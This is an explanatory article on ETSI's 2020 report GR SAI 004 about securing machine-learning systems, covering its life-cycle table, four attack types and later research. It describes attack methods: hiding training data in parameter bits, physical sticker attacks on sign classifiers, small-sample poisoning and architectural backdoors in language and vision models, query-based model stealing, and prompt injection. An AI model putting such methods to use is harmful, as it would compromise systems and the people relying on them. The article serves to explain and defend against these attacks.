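# ETSI GR SAI 004: the 2020 problem statement on securing artificial intelligence

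## Why ETSI wrote a problem statement, 2019 to 2020

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) is a 24-page report on what makes machine-learning systems hard to secure. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. The European standards body ETSI completed the report on 15 December 2020 and published it that month as GR SAI 004. It covers machine-learning systems from collecting data to updating a deployed model, describes four types of attack, and includes several pages on bias, ethics and explainability. ETSI replaced it in January 2025 with *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a report of the same length numbered TR 104 221.

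ETSI wanted to settle what the problems in securing AI were before it wrote rules about them, so this report contains no rules or compliance tests, which are what standards bodies mostly publish. When ETSI (2019) announced the work, it said there was no shared understanding of what counts as an attack on AI, or of how such an attack arises and spreads.

### ETSI and its types of document

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a not-for-profit association based in Sophia Antipolis, in southern France. In 2020 it had more than 900 member organisations, including companies, universities and government bodies. It writes technical standards for telecommunications and computing, such as those for GSM mobile telephony, and the European Union recognises it as a European standards organisation.

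An ETSI document's authority depends on its type. Some types are purely informative, meaning they explain a subject. Others can be normative, meaning they set requirements that a product or organisation must meet before anyone can claim it conforms. *Understanding standards*, ETSI's guide to its publications, distinguishes the types as follows.

| Type | Who approves it | Can it set requirements? |
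|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | The Industry Specification Group that produced it | No |
| Group Specification (GS) | The Industry Specification Group that produced it | Yes, though it may hold only explanation |
| Technical Report (TR) | The Technical Committee that drafted it | No |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The Technical Committee that drafted it | Yes; ETSI uses it when speed matters |
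| European Standard (EN) | ETSI's European national standards organisations | Yes; ETSI uses it for specifically European needs or at the European Commission's request |

Even a document full of requirements is voluntary in itself. It gains force when a law refers to it or a buyer writes it into a contract.

ETSI members form an Industry Specification Group around one subject, and its reports represent only the views of the members who took part. The 2020 problem statement carries a disclaimer to that effect on its cover. A company could borrow its vocabulary or use it as a checklist, but could not claim to comply with it, because it contains no requirements. Industry Specification Groups also may not take on work that falls under a standardisation request, the European Commission's formal order for standards, as ETSI (2023) explained when it turned the group behind the problem statement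 into a Technical Committee.

### The terms the report relies on

For ETSI, securing AI means ensuring the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems throughout their life. These are the three classic properties of computer security, and the problem statement defines them in the usual way.

Confidentiality is the assurance that only authorised people can get at information. The bank loses it if an outsider can work out whose transactions the model learned from by sending it enough queries. Integrity is the assurance that information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete. A criminal damages it by slipping false labels into the bank's records so that stolen-card payments look legitimate. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system and use it on demand. It fails if the model stops responding on a busy Saturday and payments go through unchecked.

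The other basic distinction is between training and inference. In training, developers run the model repeatedly on data for which they already know the desired output, and after each pass they adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces, until it is accurate enough. The bank's model might be trained on several years of past payments. ETSI's account of training fits labelled data best, but the problem statement also covers unsupervised learning, in which the model searches unlabelled data for structure. In inference, the finished model is put to use, for example to score a payment that a customer made this morning. The distinction matters for security because an attacker can interfere at either point, by corrupting what the model learns or by tailoring what the finished model receives.

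### The launch of the Securing AI group

ETSI set up its Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence at the start of October 2019 and scheduled its first meeting for 23 October. The founding members ETSI named were the British and Spanish telephone operators BT and Telefónica, the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the consultancy Cadzow Communications. Most of them work in telecommunications, which is probably why the group used a telecommunications document as its model.

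ETSI's stated reason for creating the group was broader than anything in the later report. Its announcement warned that autonomous machines might make decisions that harm the people relying on them, either by design or because someone had maliciously interfered. ETSI therefore wanted to reassess the standard cycle of network defence, in which an organisation identifies its risks, protects against them, detects attacks and responds. The announcement does not explain where this cycle fails once a machine acts on its own, and the problem statement does not return to the subject.

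The group adopted three aims. The first was to secure AI itself from attack, for example when an intruder tries to fool a face-recognition gate. The second was to defend other systems against attackers who use AI to improve older methods, such as by cloning a voice to get past a bank's telephone check. The third was to use AI for defence, for example by having a model search network traffic for signs of intrusion.

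ETSI began with a threat ontology, a report on the data supply chain, and the problem statement. The ontology was an agreed vocabulary for what an AI threat is and how it differs from a threat to ordinary systems. The supply chain report covered how developers obtain training data and how to keep those data intact as they pass between organisations.

At its second meeting, in January 2020, the group chose Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair, with Kate Reed of the NCSC and Tieyan Li of Huawei as first and second vice chairs. ETSI (2020) reported the appointments and listed two further pieces of work, reports on mitigating AI threats and on testing the security of AI. It still described the problem statement as the document that would guide the group.

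### The model from 2014

ETSI had started a security programme with a problem statement before. *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); NFV Security; Problem Statement* (2014), numbered NFV-SEC 001, dealt with a change in how operators build telephone and data networks. Network functions virtualisation replaces dedicated hardware, such as firewalls and routers, with software on ordinary servers, where a program called a hypervisor lets several functions share one machine.

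The NFV security experts asked whether each vulnerability was a new problem or an existing one "in different guises". They excluded weaknesses of networks or of virtualisation that combining the two left unchanged. They drew the threats as two overlapping circles, one for the known dangers of networking and one for those of virtualisation, and the document covers the overlap. They also removed from the overlap the threats that a hypervisor can reduce by inspecting the software running on top of it.

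Hypervisor start-up illustrates the test. A hypervisor may need a network connection to fetch its security keys and settings when it boots. If that connection runs through a network function hosted on the same hypervisor, neither can start first. Operators with dedicated hardware did not face this circular dependency, so ETSI included the problem in the document and outlined a remedy, a management network that never passes through a virtualised forwarding function. Eavesdropping on traffic and denial-of-service attacks did not seem to change under virtualisation, so ETSI only listed them briefly.

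The 2014 document names ten areas of concern, from checking that a network's functions connect only in permitted ways to isolating administrators from one another. A table lists them by clause number but doesn't score their likelihood or damage. Recommendations appear under the individual concerns rather than in a general list. For example, the experts believed that no product or standard covered connection checking across a whole system, and they suggested that this could be a gap in standards. One short passage, on hidden test interfaces, offers guidance to ETSI's own working groups.

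The pages on attackers come closest to a ranking. They place the parties in a hierarchy of contracts, from the network's end-customers down to whoever secures the building, and limit the attacks of "initial interest" to three kinds: those from a higher level against a lower one, those between parties on the same level, and those by insiders. Attacks by a hosting company on its own guests are still considered possible but have lower priority, partly because a host that degraded its own service would ruin its reputation.

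The 2014 list proved useful even though it was unranked. The NFV security group began as an exploratory body of experts and received a mandate to develop standards in 2015. Most of the work it took on afterwards addressed problems from the list, with a few exceptions such as reports on regulatory concerns and retained data. ETSI had this record in mind in 2019 when it called the document "highly influential" and promised to repeat the exercise for AI.

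### What ETSI announced and what it published

The document planned in the 2019 announcement was meant to do more than the earlier document on which it was modelled. It would "define and prioritize potential AI threats along with recommended actions", and the group would use those recommendations to set the scope and timescales of its later work.

The published problem statement defines threats but does not rank them. ETSI calls training the most critical phase of the life cycle because it establishes how the system will behave, but several different attacks can fall within that phase. A reader with money for one defence could not tell from this whether to spend it on vetting the training data or on limiting what outsiders can learn by querying the model. ETSI also remarks that corrupting the data set is often the most direct way to poison a model, but this compares only methods within one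 type of attack.

GR SAI 004 also recommends few actions. Its clearest pointer to future standards is one sentence in the clause on testing, where ETSI expects that standardising adversarial testing and formal verification will be important for the robustness of models. Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make a model fail, and formal verification means proving mathematically that a model's outputs stay within its specification. ETSI does not say there who should write these standards or when. The other advice, such as handling updates to a model's parameters with care, is scattered through the document. It is meant for people who build systems and sets no task or deadline for the group.

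ETSI did not explain the change, but one likely reason is a shortage of evidence. To rank threats, an analyst has to estimate how often each occurs and how much harm it does. The problem statement notes that theoretical attacks were plentiful, while practical ones with real motive and impact were less common. The 2014 experts could at least reason from contracts and commercial interest about who would attack whom. The AI group sorted attackers by how much they know about a system's internals, which helps describe an attack but gives little indication of how likely it is.

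The form of the document also changed. ETSI had announced a "specification", like the 2014 text, which is a Group Specification, but it issued a Group Report. The standard notice on wording near the front of the report omits "shall", the verb that marks a requirement in ETSI's drafting rules, although the 2014 notice includes it. The change made little practical difference, since the 2014 text was also mostly explanation.

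The problem statement follows its 2014 model more closely in its choice of subject. As before, the group set aside generic challenges, its term for security problems that all hardware and software share, and kept to those specific to machine learning. Most of the text covers one of the group's three aims, defending AI systems. Attackers' misuse of AI has one short clause and several of the examples, and defenders' use of AI comes up only briefly, in an account of a malware detector.

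ETSI had already announced the mitigation and testing reports by January 2020, eleven months before it published the problem statement that was supposed to determine the scope of such work. Drafts of the problem statement may well have shaped those projects. The mitigation report of March 2021 did take its list of attacks from the final version, but that version contained no recommendations for later work.

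Leadbeater described the result in more modest terms than the launch announcement had used. In the press release of 13 January 2021, he said the report was meant to give a "comprehensive definition of the challenges" in securing AI (ETSI, 2021). He did not mention priorities or recommendations, and he said that work on the threat ontology, the data supply chain and testing was going on in parallel. He justified the project by saying that people talked a great deal about the ethics of AI but not at all about standards for its security, although automated networks were coming to depend on such standards.

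In its announcement, as it appears in SecurityWorldMarket's *Devising the world's first standards for securing AI*, ETSI calls the group the first standardisation initiative dedicated to securing AI. ITWeb's *First global standards for securing AI on the way* (2021) has the same sentence, but both articles follow ETSI's text so closely that neither counts as independent confirmation. The claim is plausible if "initiative" means a standing group with this one subject. But NIST, the US standards agency, was also working on the subject, and its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them is the only entry in the problem statement's bibliography.

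## How the 2020 report defines the problem, stage by stage

ETSI defines artificial intelligence as a system's ability to handle representations and procedures for tasks that "would be considered intelligent if performed by a human". The representations can be explicit, like a written rule, or implicit, like the numbers inside a neural network. The definition is broad, as ETSI concedes, and would cover a chess program from the 1970s. ETSI also mentions an alternative classification by the Association for Computing Machinery, which splits AI into eleven categories with many sub-categories, some of which nobody has yet put into practice.

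ETSI therefore keeps the broad definition but limits the analysis to machine learning, because machine learning and deep learning had made AI practical. The analysis covers supervised learning, unsupervised learning, semi-supervised learning (where only some of the data have labels) and reinforcement learning (where software learns by acting and collecting rewards). This restriction affects the report's scope more than the definition does. For example, a medical program built from hand-written rules counts as AI, but most of the report does not apply to it because it has no training data to corrupt.

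### The life cycle

ETSI divides the life of a machine-learning system into eight stages and identifies which of the three security properties are at risk in each. Developers repeat the building, training and testing stages until the model is good enough. The report leaves out generic security challenges, such as the theft of a password to the server that holds the training data, even though such a theft could do more damage than any problem the report covers.

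The first two columns below are ETSI's own table. The third condenses the clauses behind it.

| Stage | Properties at risk | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity | Poisoned or carelessly collected data |
| Data curation | Integrity | Wrong labels, faulty augmentation, bias |
| Model design | Generic issues only | None specific to machine learning |
| Software build | Generic issues only | None specific to machine learning |
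| Training | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Leaked training data, backdoors, denial of features |
| Testing | Availability | Inputs that make the model fail |
| Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Membership inference, model inversion, input attacks |
| Upgrades | Integrity, availability | Poisoned parameters, backdoors that an update sets off |

At the data acquisition stage, an attacker can poison the data, but ETSI also counts accidental damage. For example, a bank could damage its own fraud model by mixing payments in different currencies without converting them. Curation, which includes cleaning and labelling the data, carries similar risks. Supervised learning depends on accurate labels, so labelling errors can harm the model. Developers also often augment a small data set with altered or synthetic examples. If the bank generates synthetic examples of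 fraud because it has too few real ones, the model will learn any errors in them. ETSI doesn't list confidentiality as an issue at either stage, presumably because stealing a data set isn't a threat specific to AI.

One integrity risk in training comes from transfer learning, in which developers use a few new examples to adapt a network trained for one task to another. A few malicious examples can be enough to redirect the network, and a backdoor in the original can carry over to the adapted version. ETSI suggests that meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly, may make such manipulation easier. An attacker who can change the learning algorithm can also make the model fail on chosen cases while it still passes the client's tests.

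The report also lists a more unusual problem, "denial of features". Some methods for grouping unlabelled records weight each feature by how well it separates the groups. An attacker who knows the weights can reverse their effect, so that the most informative features count least. For example, if distance from home separates stolen-card payments from normal ones, the attack would make the system almost ignore distance.

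ETSI calls this an attack on availability, although the system still responds, just badly. The testing row has the same problem. ETSI reasons that a model that fails on adversarial inputs doesn't meet its specification, so the function the user needs is unavailable. By that logic, nearly every wrong answer is a loss of availability, yet ETSI treats wrong answers in the deployment row as a loss of integrity. These problems make the availability entries the least reliable part of the table.

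Testers normally check a model on data held back from training. Adversarial testing can expose further failures, but it cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can show this, at least in principle. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so there are far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Efficient methods instead calculate a region that must contain the outputs for a whole range of inputs. If the entire region meets the specification, so does the output for every input in that range.

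Once a model is in use, outsiders can try to learn about its data. In membership inference, someone who has a data sample and access to the model works out whether the sample was in the training set. If the model was trained on data from an HIV clinic's patients, membership alone could reveal a diagnosis. In model inversion, someone works back from a prediction to the input, for instance from a name to the face that a recognition system associates with it. The model itself may also leak if it runs on a device its owner doesn't control. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor, can help prevent this, but ETSI warns that it may be slower than ordinary processors or graphics chips.

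The other deployment risks are inputs altered to produce a wrong result, backdoors planted earlier, and disguised malware that disables the service. During an upgrade, new parameters may be poisoned, and a backdoor from the training stage may stay dormant until an update activates it.

### Hiding training data in a model

ETSI's examples of lost confidentiality during training come from *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), by Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov. In one example, an attacker with some knowledge of the parameters can leak information through their unused bits.

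Computers commonly store a parameter as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. Overwriting the lowest 16 bits changes a parameter by less than 1%, which rarely affects a model's answers. A model with ten million parameters therefore has 160 million spare bits, or 20 megabytes. That is enough for 200,000 of the bank's payment records at 100 bytes each, or more with compression.

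Song and colleagues trained models normally, then compressed and encrypted part of the training data and wrote it into the low bits of the parameters, from which they could read it back without error. In a classifier for online discussion group posts, they overwrote 22 of the 32 bits in each of 2.6 million parameters. This stored 57 million bits, equivalent to 70% of the training data after compression, and accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.60%. An image classifier tolerated 18 overwritten bits per parameter. None of the eight models they tested lost more than 0.17 percentage points of accuracy, so 16 bits is a cautious figure.

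However, the attacker needs much more than "some knowledge" of the parameters. In this scenario, the attacker supplies the training code, and the data's owner runs it on a secure machine with no outside connection. Information can leave only in the finished model, so the attacker must then obtain the model's parameters, for example when the owner publishes the model.

ETSI's other example works for an attacker who can only send queries. The malicious code adds artificial inputs to the training data, with labels that encode the secret. The attacker later submits the same inputs and reads the labels back. Song and colleagues used this method to recover 17 complete face images from a model that only classified gender, at one bit per query. ETSI correctly describes this attacker as having zero knowledge of the data and parameters, but omits that the attacker wrote part of the training software.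 Both attacks could fit equally well under the software build stage, where ETSI found nothing specific to machine learning.

### Backdoors in model design and software build

Later research makes the two "generic issues only" rows hard to accept as written. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in a network's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that designers choose before training. Discarding the parameters and retraining from scratch removes a backdoor stored in the parameters, but not one built into the architecture.

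An added connection carries the original image past the learned layers to a point near the end of the network. A fixed formula there, with no parameters for training to adjust, multiplies two quantities, one that rises steeply with white pixels and another that does so with black pixels. The product is large only where both colours occur in the same small patch, as in a checkerboard, and it then outweighs the network's other internal values.

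To test this, the researchers wiped the parameters of backdoored networks and retrained them to recognise twelve celebrities. This removed backdoors planted through the data or the parameters, but not the one built into the architecture. A small checkerboard in the corner of a photograph still reduced accuracy to random guessing, and in one example the network labelled every face as Will Smith. An attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, and the backdoor slightly reduced normal accuracy.

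*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build a detector for any trigger pattern without affecting normal performance. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used the method to breach confidentiality. Servers often process several users' requests in a batch. A few extra operations in the model can copy data from one position in the batch to another, so that an attacker receives or replaces another user's answer.

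Küchler and colleagues also wrote a tool that can prove a model keeps the data of users in the same batch separate. It flagged more than 200 models from the public repository Hugging Face that have a confidentiality problem in their design, because the way they compress numbers while running leaks information between users even without an attacker.

The technique also works on newer models. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) caused a model that answers questions about images to refuse every question containing a trigger word, without changing its accuracy on other questions. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) treats such attacks as a separate class from data poisoning and backdoors in the parameters.

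For software build, the relevant work concerns compilers, which translate a model into fast code for particular hardware. Compilers change the order of calculations, which can slightly change the result because computers round numbers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, designed models that magnify these differences. The backdoor's trigger did nothing before compilation, and four backdoor detectors detected nothing wrong. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time.

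ETSI's position still has a good defence. Software has an old problem with hidden functions that someone slips into code and later triggers with a secret input. The long-standing remedies are to get code from a trustworthy source, check that nobody has changed it, and have someone read it. ETSI did tell builders to consider generic challenges at both stages. Bober-Irizar and colleagues themselves recommend looking for unusual components and rejecting architectures that connect the input directly to the output. Their paper appeared eighteen months after the problem statement, so only ETSI's 2025 reissue could have taken it into account.

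But ordinary code review may not be enough. Langford and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change only the file that defines the model, using standard components. They assumed the victim checks that file, isolates the model and trains it on private data. In their user study, developers identified the backdoored components as suspicious only 37% of the time. Published versions of the same standard network often differ in small ways, so an odd connection doesn't stand out.

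A malicious architecture reaches its victim by a generic route, but its resistance to retraining and the tools needed to find it are not generic. Model design should therefore have at least an integrity entry in the table, and probably a confidentiality entry as well. The case for changing the software build row is weaker, because the attack by Chen and colleagues starts with a specially prepared model, so much of the problem arises before compilation. They also found natural triggers in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had prepared, but they started from inputs on which the model was almost undecided.

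### Bias, ethics and explainability

ETSI discusses bias, ethics and explainability in a clause on design challenges and unintentional factors, but seems unsure whether they are security issues. It first allows that they can be security challenges or features that attackers exploit. It then says that bias may mean only that a system fails to do its job. According to ETSI, ethical concerns affect whether people trust a system but have no direct bearing on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and explainability has more to do with assurance and trust than with security.

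For bias, this fits badly with the rest of the report. Integrity includes completeness, and a data set that misses part of the population is incomplete. One of ETSI's examples, a survey that includes only people willing to answer, has this fault. ETSI also lists unbiased data among the integrity challenges of curation. Its distinction between bias and intended behaviour is more useful. A self-driving car that errs on the side of caution, for example, is doing what its designers wanted.

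Much of the report's ethics material has little to do with security, such as its example of a website that asks visitors who should die in a car accident. Some of it is more relevant to security than ETSI acknowledges. For example, the warning that virtual assistants can expose a company's business data describes a loss of confidentiality.

Explainability is also more closely related to security than ETSI suggests. People can follow a simple decision tree, but they struggle to say why a neural network gave a particular answer or why its architecture works. Langford and colleagues found that developers' preferences between architectures depended more on coding style than on whether a backdoor was present. If designers could usually explain the connections in an architecture, an unexplained one would be easier to question.

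ETSI uses Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, to show that bias can enter a system after deployment. Within hours, Tay was posting highly offensive messages. This is the hardest case to classify because ETSI adds that internet trolls had manipulated the bot, which sounds more like an attack than an accident. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to AI, describes a coordinated campaign in which users sent the bot abusive messages until it produced similar ones.

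The attack on Tay was poisoning in the strict sense only if the bot learned from what users told it. According to PCWorld, Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, but many people believed that phrases users told Tay to repeat also entered its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated the phrases, users controlled individual outputs without changing the model. If it learned from them, users poisoned its training data through the ordinary chat window, and its bias was the result.

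The second reading is more likely, since PromptRiskDB attributes the outcome to Tay's ability to learn from conversations. Tay's case also exposes a gap in the life cycle, which puts data acquisition first and deployment seventh. Tay kept acquiring data after deployment, from anyone who wrote to it. A developer who saw only a bias problem might rebalance the original data set, but that would not stop the next group of trolls.

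## The attacks the report describes, and how they were reclassified in 2021

The trolls who manipulated Tay could do so just by sending it messages, without access to its code. Under ETSI's definitions, this was a zero knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows a system's inputs and outputs but nothing about its internal design. In a partial knowledge attack, the attacker also has a limited understanding of the internal design, such as knowing the type of network but not its parameters. In a full knowledge attack, the attacker completely understands the system's design and operation.

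These levels cover what attackers know but not what they can change. A worker who labels photographs may know nothing about the model and still be able to corrupt it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), therefore lists attackers' capabilities separately from their knowledge. These include control over the training data, the model or the source code, and the ability to send queries.

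### Four attacks on one classifier

Suppose a carmaker trains a model to recognise traffic signs in photographs. ETSI's four types of attack would affect it in different ways.

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the making of the model so that it later misbehaves. The most direct method is to corrupt the data, for instance by adding photographs of stop signs labelled as speed limits. An attacker can also interfere with the learning algorithm. ETSI's example is federated learning, in which many participants train models on their own data and a server combines the results. If the carmaker's customers took part through their cars, anyone who controlled some of the cars could send in corrupted results. The third method, which ETSI calls model poisoning, is to replace the finished model with another. Vassilev and colleagues classify the damage by its extent. It is a loss of availability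 if the model becomes useless on all signs, and a loss of integrity if the model misreads only a few chosen signs.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input without changing the model, for example by putting stickers on a real stop sign. The attack happens during inference and damages integrity, because the model gives a wrong answer. ETSI points out that the attacker doesn't have to break into the system, which "simply behaves as it should".

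A backdoor attack has two steps. To attack a model that reads road signs, for example, the attacker first adds training photographs of signs bearing a yellow square, all labelled as speed limits. Later the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, and the model reads it as a speed limit. The model still reads ordinary signs correctly, so normal testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Backdoors usually compromise integrity, but they can also breach confidentiality if the trigger makes the model reveal training data.

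In reverse engineering, which breaches confidentiality, the attacker sends photographs to the finished classifier and studies its outputs to find out how it works or what data it was trained on.

ETSI distinguishes the three attacks by when the attacker must act, which is only during training for poisoning, only during inference for evasion, and during both for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues likewise find that backdoors are the only attacks on predictive models that need control over both training and test data. But ETSI doesn't apply the rule consistently. In its clause on upgrades, a change to the model's parameters can set off a backdoor without any specially designed input.

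### Altered road signs

ETSI's traffic-sign example of evasion comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers built two classifiers. They trained one on the 17 most common signs in a US data set, and it was 91% accurate on test images. They trained the other on German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate. They had full knowledge of both classifiers.

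A pattern calculated to fool a model on one photograph may fail when the camera moves, so the researchers searched for a single pattern that would work on average across many photographs, taken at different distances and angles or altered by computer. The search penalised large changes and colours a printer could not reproduce, and confined the changes to areas of the sign where they would look like graffiti.

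They then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. The US classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. When they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a smartphone, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against the other classifier, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames. A less effective design, which imitated "LOVE HATE" graffiti, worked against the US classifier from 10 of the 15 positions.

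These figures depend on the researchers cropping each image by hand. With partly random cropping, the intended misreading occurred in 70% of cases for the US classifier and 60% for the other, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. A self-driving car also has to find a sign in the scene before reading it, which is the job of a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a reply on this point, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes it as showing that the best detectors of the time withstood the attack. But Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector called YOLO.

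ETSI mentions none of this. It says only that a small change to a sign can completely change how a system interprets it. This is a fair description of the two classifiers, but it is too broad for a car's entire vision system.

### Backdoors from a few poisoned samples

For backdoors, ETSI cites *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, in which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition. Their data set had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and could only add a few images labelled with the name of the person to impersonate. Earlier studies had often let the attacker control a large part of the training set, such as 20%.

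In one experiment the trigger was a pair of purple sunglasses. The researchers blended the glasses into 57 training images at 20% strength, which made them hard for a person to notice. When new faces had the glasses at full strength, the trained model identified more than 90% of those faces as the target. Another version used a single photograph of the attacker's face as the trigger and needed only five poisoned images. This version fits ETSI's timing rule only loosely, because all the attacker does during inference is show their own face.

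The 57 poisoned images were less than 0.01% of the data set, but that figure makes the attack look more efficient than it was, because all of them carried the same person's label. The average person had only about 470 images, so for a typical target the poisoned images would be about a tenth of the examples from which the model learned that person's face.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Getting such documents into a training set need not be difficult. Some published data sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains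 and replace their content.

ETSI had warned that poisoned data is hard to find in a large data set. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that a large data set doesn't reliably weaken its effect either.

### Copying a model through queries

ETSI's main source on reverse engineering is *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr and colleagues. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the paper presented the first model-stealing attacks, which worked on several online services and types of model.

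Logistic regression, one of the simplest types of model, shows how such theft is possible. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score to a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the service reports *p*, an outsider can recover the score, because *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A reported probability of 0.9, for example, means a score of about 2.2. Each query gives the outsider one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with ten inputs has 11 unknowns, so 11 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them all.

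Neural networks are harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, so attackers aim for a substitute that performs about as well.

An attacker can also use a substitute to prepare another attack. Someone with a copy of the traffic-sign classifier could use their full knowledge of the copy to design stickers that fool it, then try them on the original. This often works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool similar ones. ETSI's knowledge levels therefore describe what an attacker knows at the start, and an attacker who begins with zero knowledge may learn more.

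### Swapped models and prompt injection

Model poisoning, in ETSI's sense, fits poorly with the rest of the report. ETSI compares replacing a model's files to a traditional cyberattack, yet elsewhere it excludes generic challenges. The replacement also breaks the timing rule, because it happens after the model has been trained and deployed. The usual remedy, in which the carmaker checks the file's digital fingerprint before loading it, is also generic.

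Vassilev and colleagues use the same term for an attack more specific to machine learning, in which someone changes a model directly to make it behave maliciously. Their examples include corrupted updates in federated learning, which ETSI counts as algorithm poisoning, and models sabotaged by a supplier. A fingerprint doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, because the file is exactly what the supplier meant to deliver. This definition would have given ETSI a better reason to include model poisoning.

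Prompt injection, which the 2020 report does not mention, fits ETSI's categories less well. In this attack, someone plants instructions in the text that a language model processes. The attacker may type them directly or, in indirect prompt injection, hide them in a web page or document that the model processes for another user. The attack is possible because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

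ETSI's description of input attacks partly fits prompt injection, since the attacker changes the system's input during inference and leaves the model untouched. But ETSI had in mind small changes that lead to a wrong answer, such as a few altered pixels. An injected instruction can be a plain sentence, and it may be meant to make an assistant send out private documents. If a car used a model that follows written instructions, a poster telling it to ignore stop signs could work without anyone altering a sign. In indirect prompt injection, the victim is also often the user, whose own request was harmless.

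Vassilev and colleagues deal with this by giving generative AI a separate taxonomy. It has classes for direct and indirect prompt attacks, either of which can damage availability, integrity or privacy. For instance, a hidden instruction can reduce availability by making a model do a long task before it answers. The taxonomy also adds a fourth attacker aim, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model. This aim doesn't obviously fit any of ETSI's three security properties, because a model that gives a user dangerous instructions may be accurate and available and reveal no secrets.

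### Misuse and the "real-world" cases

The ETSI report has its own clause on misuse, but it covers different problems. One is using personal data for a purpose nobody agreed to. The other is using an AI system to do harm, such as generating speech to fool a bank's voice check.

Most of the clause on "real-world attacks that have been observed on AI systems" is also about misuse. Four of its six examples are deepfakes, imitation handwriting, synthetic voices and a chatbot that copied the speaking style of television characters. For the last three of these four, ETSI describes a research project or a product and then suggests how a criminal might use it.

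The other two examples are closer to the subject. Researchers who studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance found nine classes of attack and produced deceptive examples for eight ad classifiers. Their work was academic, although advertisers had a clear motive to try the same thing. The last example is a successful defence, a malware detector that withstood four disguising techniques in tests on almost 70,000 programs. None of the six examples describes a particular attack on a deployed AI system, with a victim and a date.

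In one such case, around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Vassilev and colleagues classify both this and the attack on Tay as poisoning. Like Tay, the filter kept learning after release, so the attackers needed no access to the original training data.

Evasion is also better documented. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A deepfake used this way is both a misuse of one AI system and an evasion attack on another, so ETSI's deepfake example was not entirely out of place. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred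 images, which didn't require the kind of calculation used to design the altered stop signs.

### The mitigation report of March 2021

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), which ETSI published three months after the problem statement, surveys defences and sorts the four attacks into two groups. It classes poisoning and backdoors as training attacks, which start while the model is in development, and evasion and reverse engineering as inference attacks, which start after deployment. It also splits reverse engineering into model stealing and data extraction, which includes membership inference and model inversion.

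ETSI also changed the definitions, and now distinguishes poisoning from backdoors mainly by purpose. Poisoning is meant to make a model less accurate, while a backdoor is meant to add a hidden function. Poisoning also now covers only tampering with training data. This makes the category more coherent by excluding the swapped model file, but it also leaves out tampering with the learning algorithm.

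ETSI divides defences into "model enhancement" defences, which modify the model, for example by retraining it, and "model-agnostic" defences, which leave it unchanged and might instead inspect its inputs. The table below condenses ETSI's table.

| Attack | Defences that modify the model | Defences that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Better data, removal of suspect data, blocking poison during training | Combining several models' answers |
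| Backdoor | Better data, removal of suspect data, trigger detection, repairing the model | Detecting or disabling triggers, detecting backdoors |
| Evasion | Preprocessing data, hardening the model, measuring robustness | Detecting altered inputs, restoring inputs or outputs |
| Model stealing | Marking ownership | Limiting queries, detecting theft, blurring outputs, fingerprinting |
| Data extraction | Privacy protection in the data or the training | Limiting queries, blurring confidence scores |

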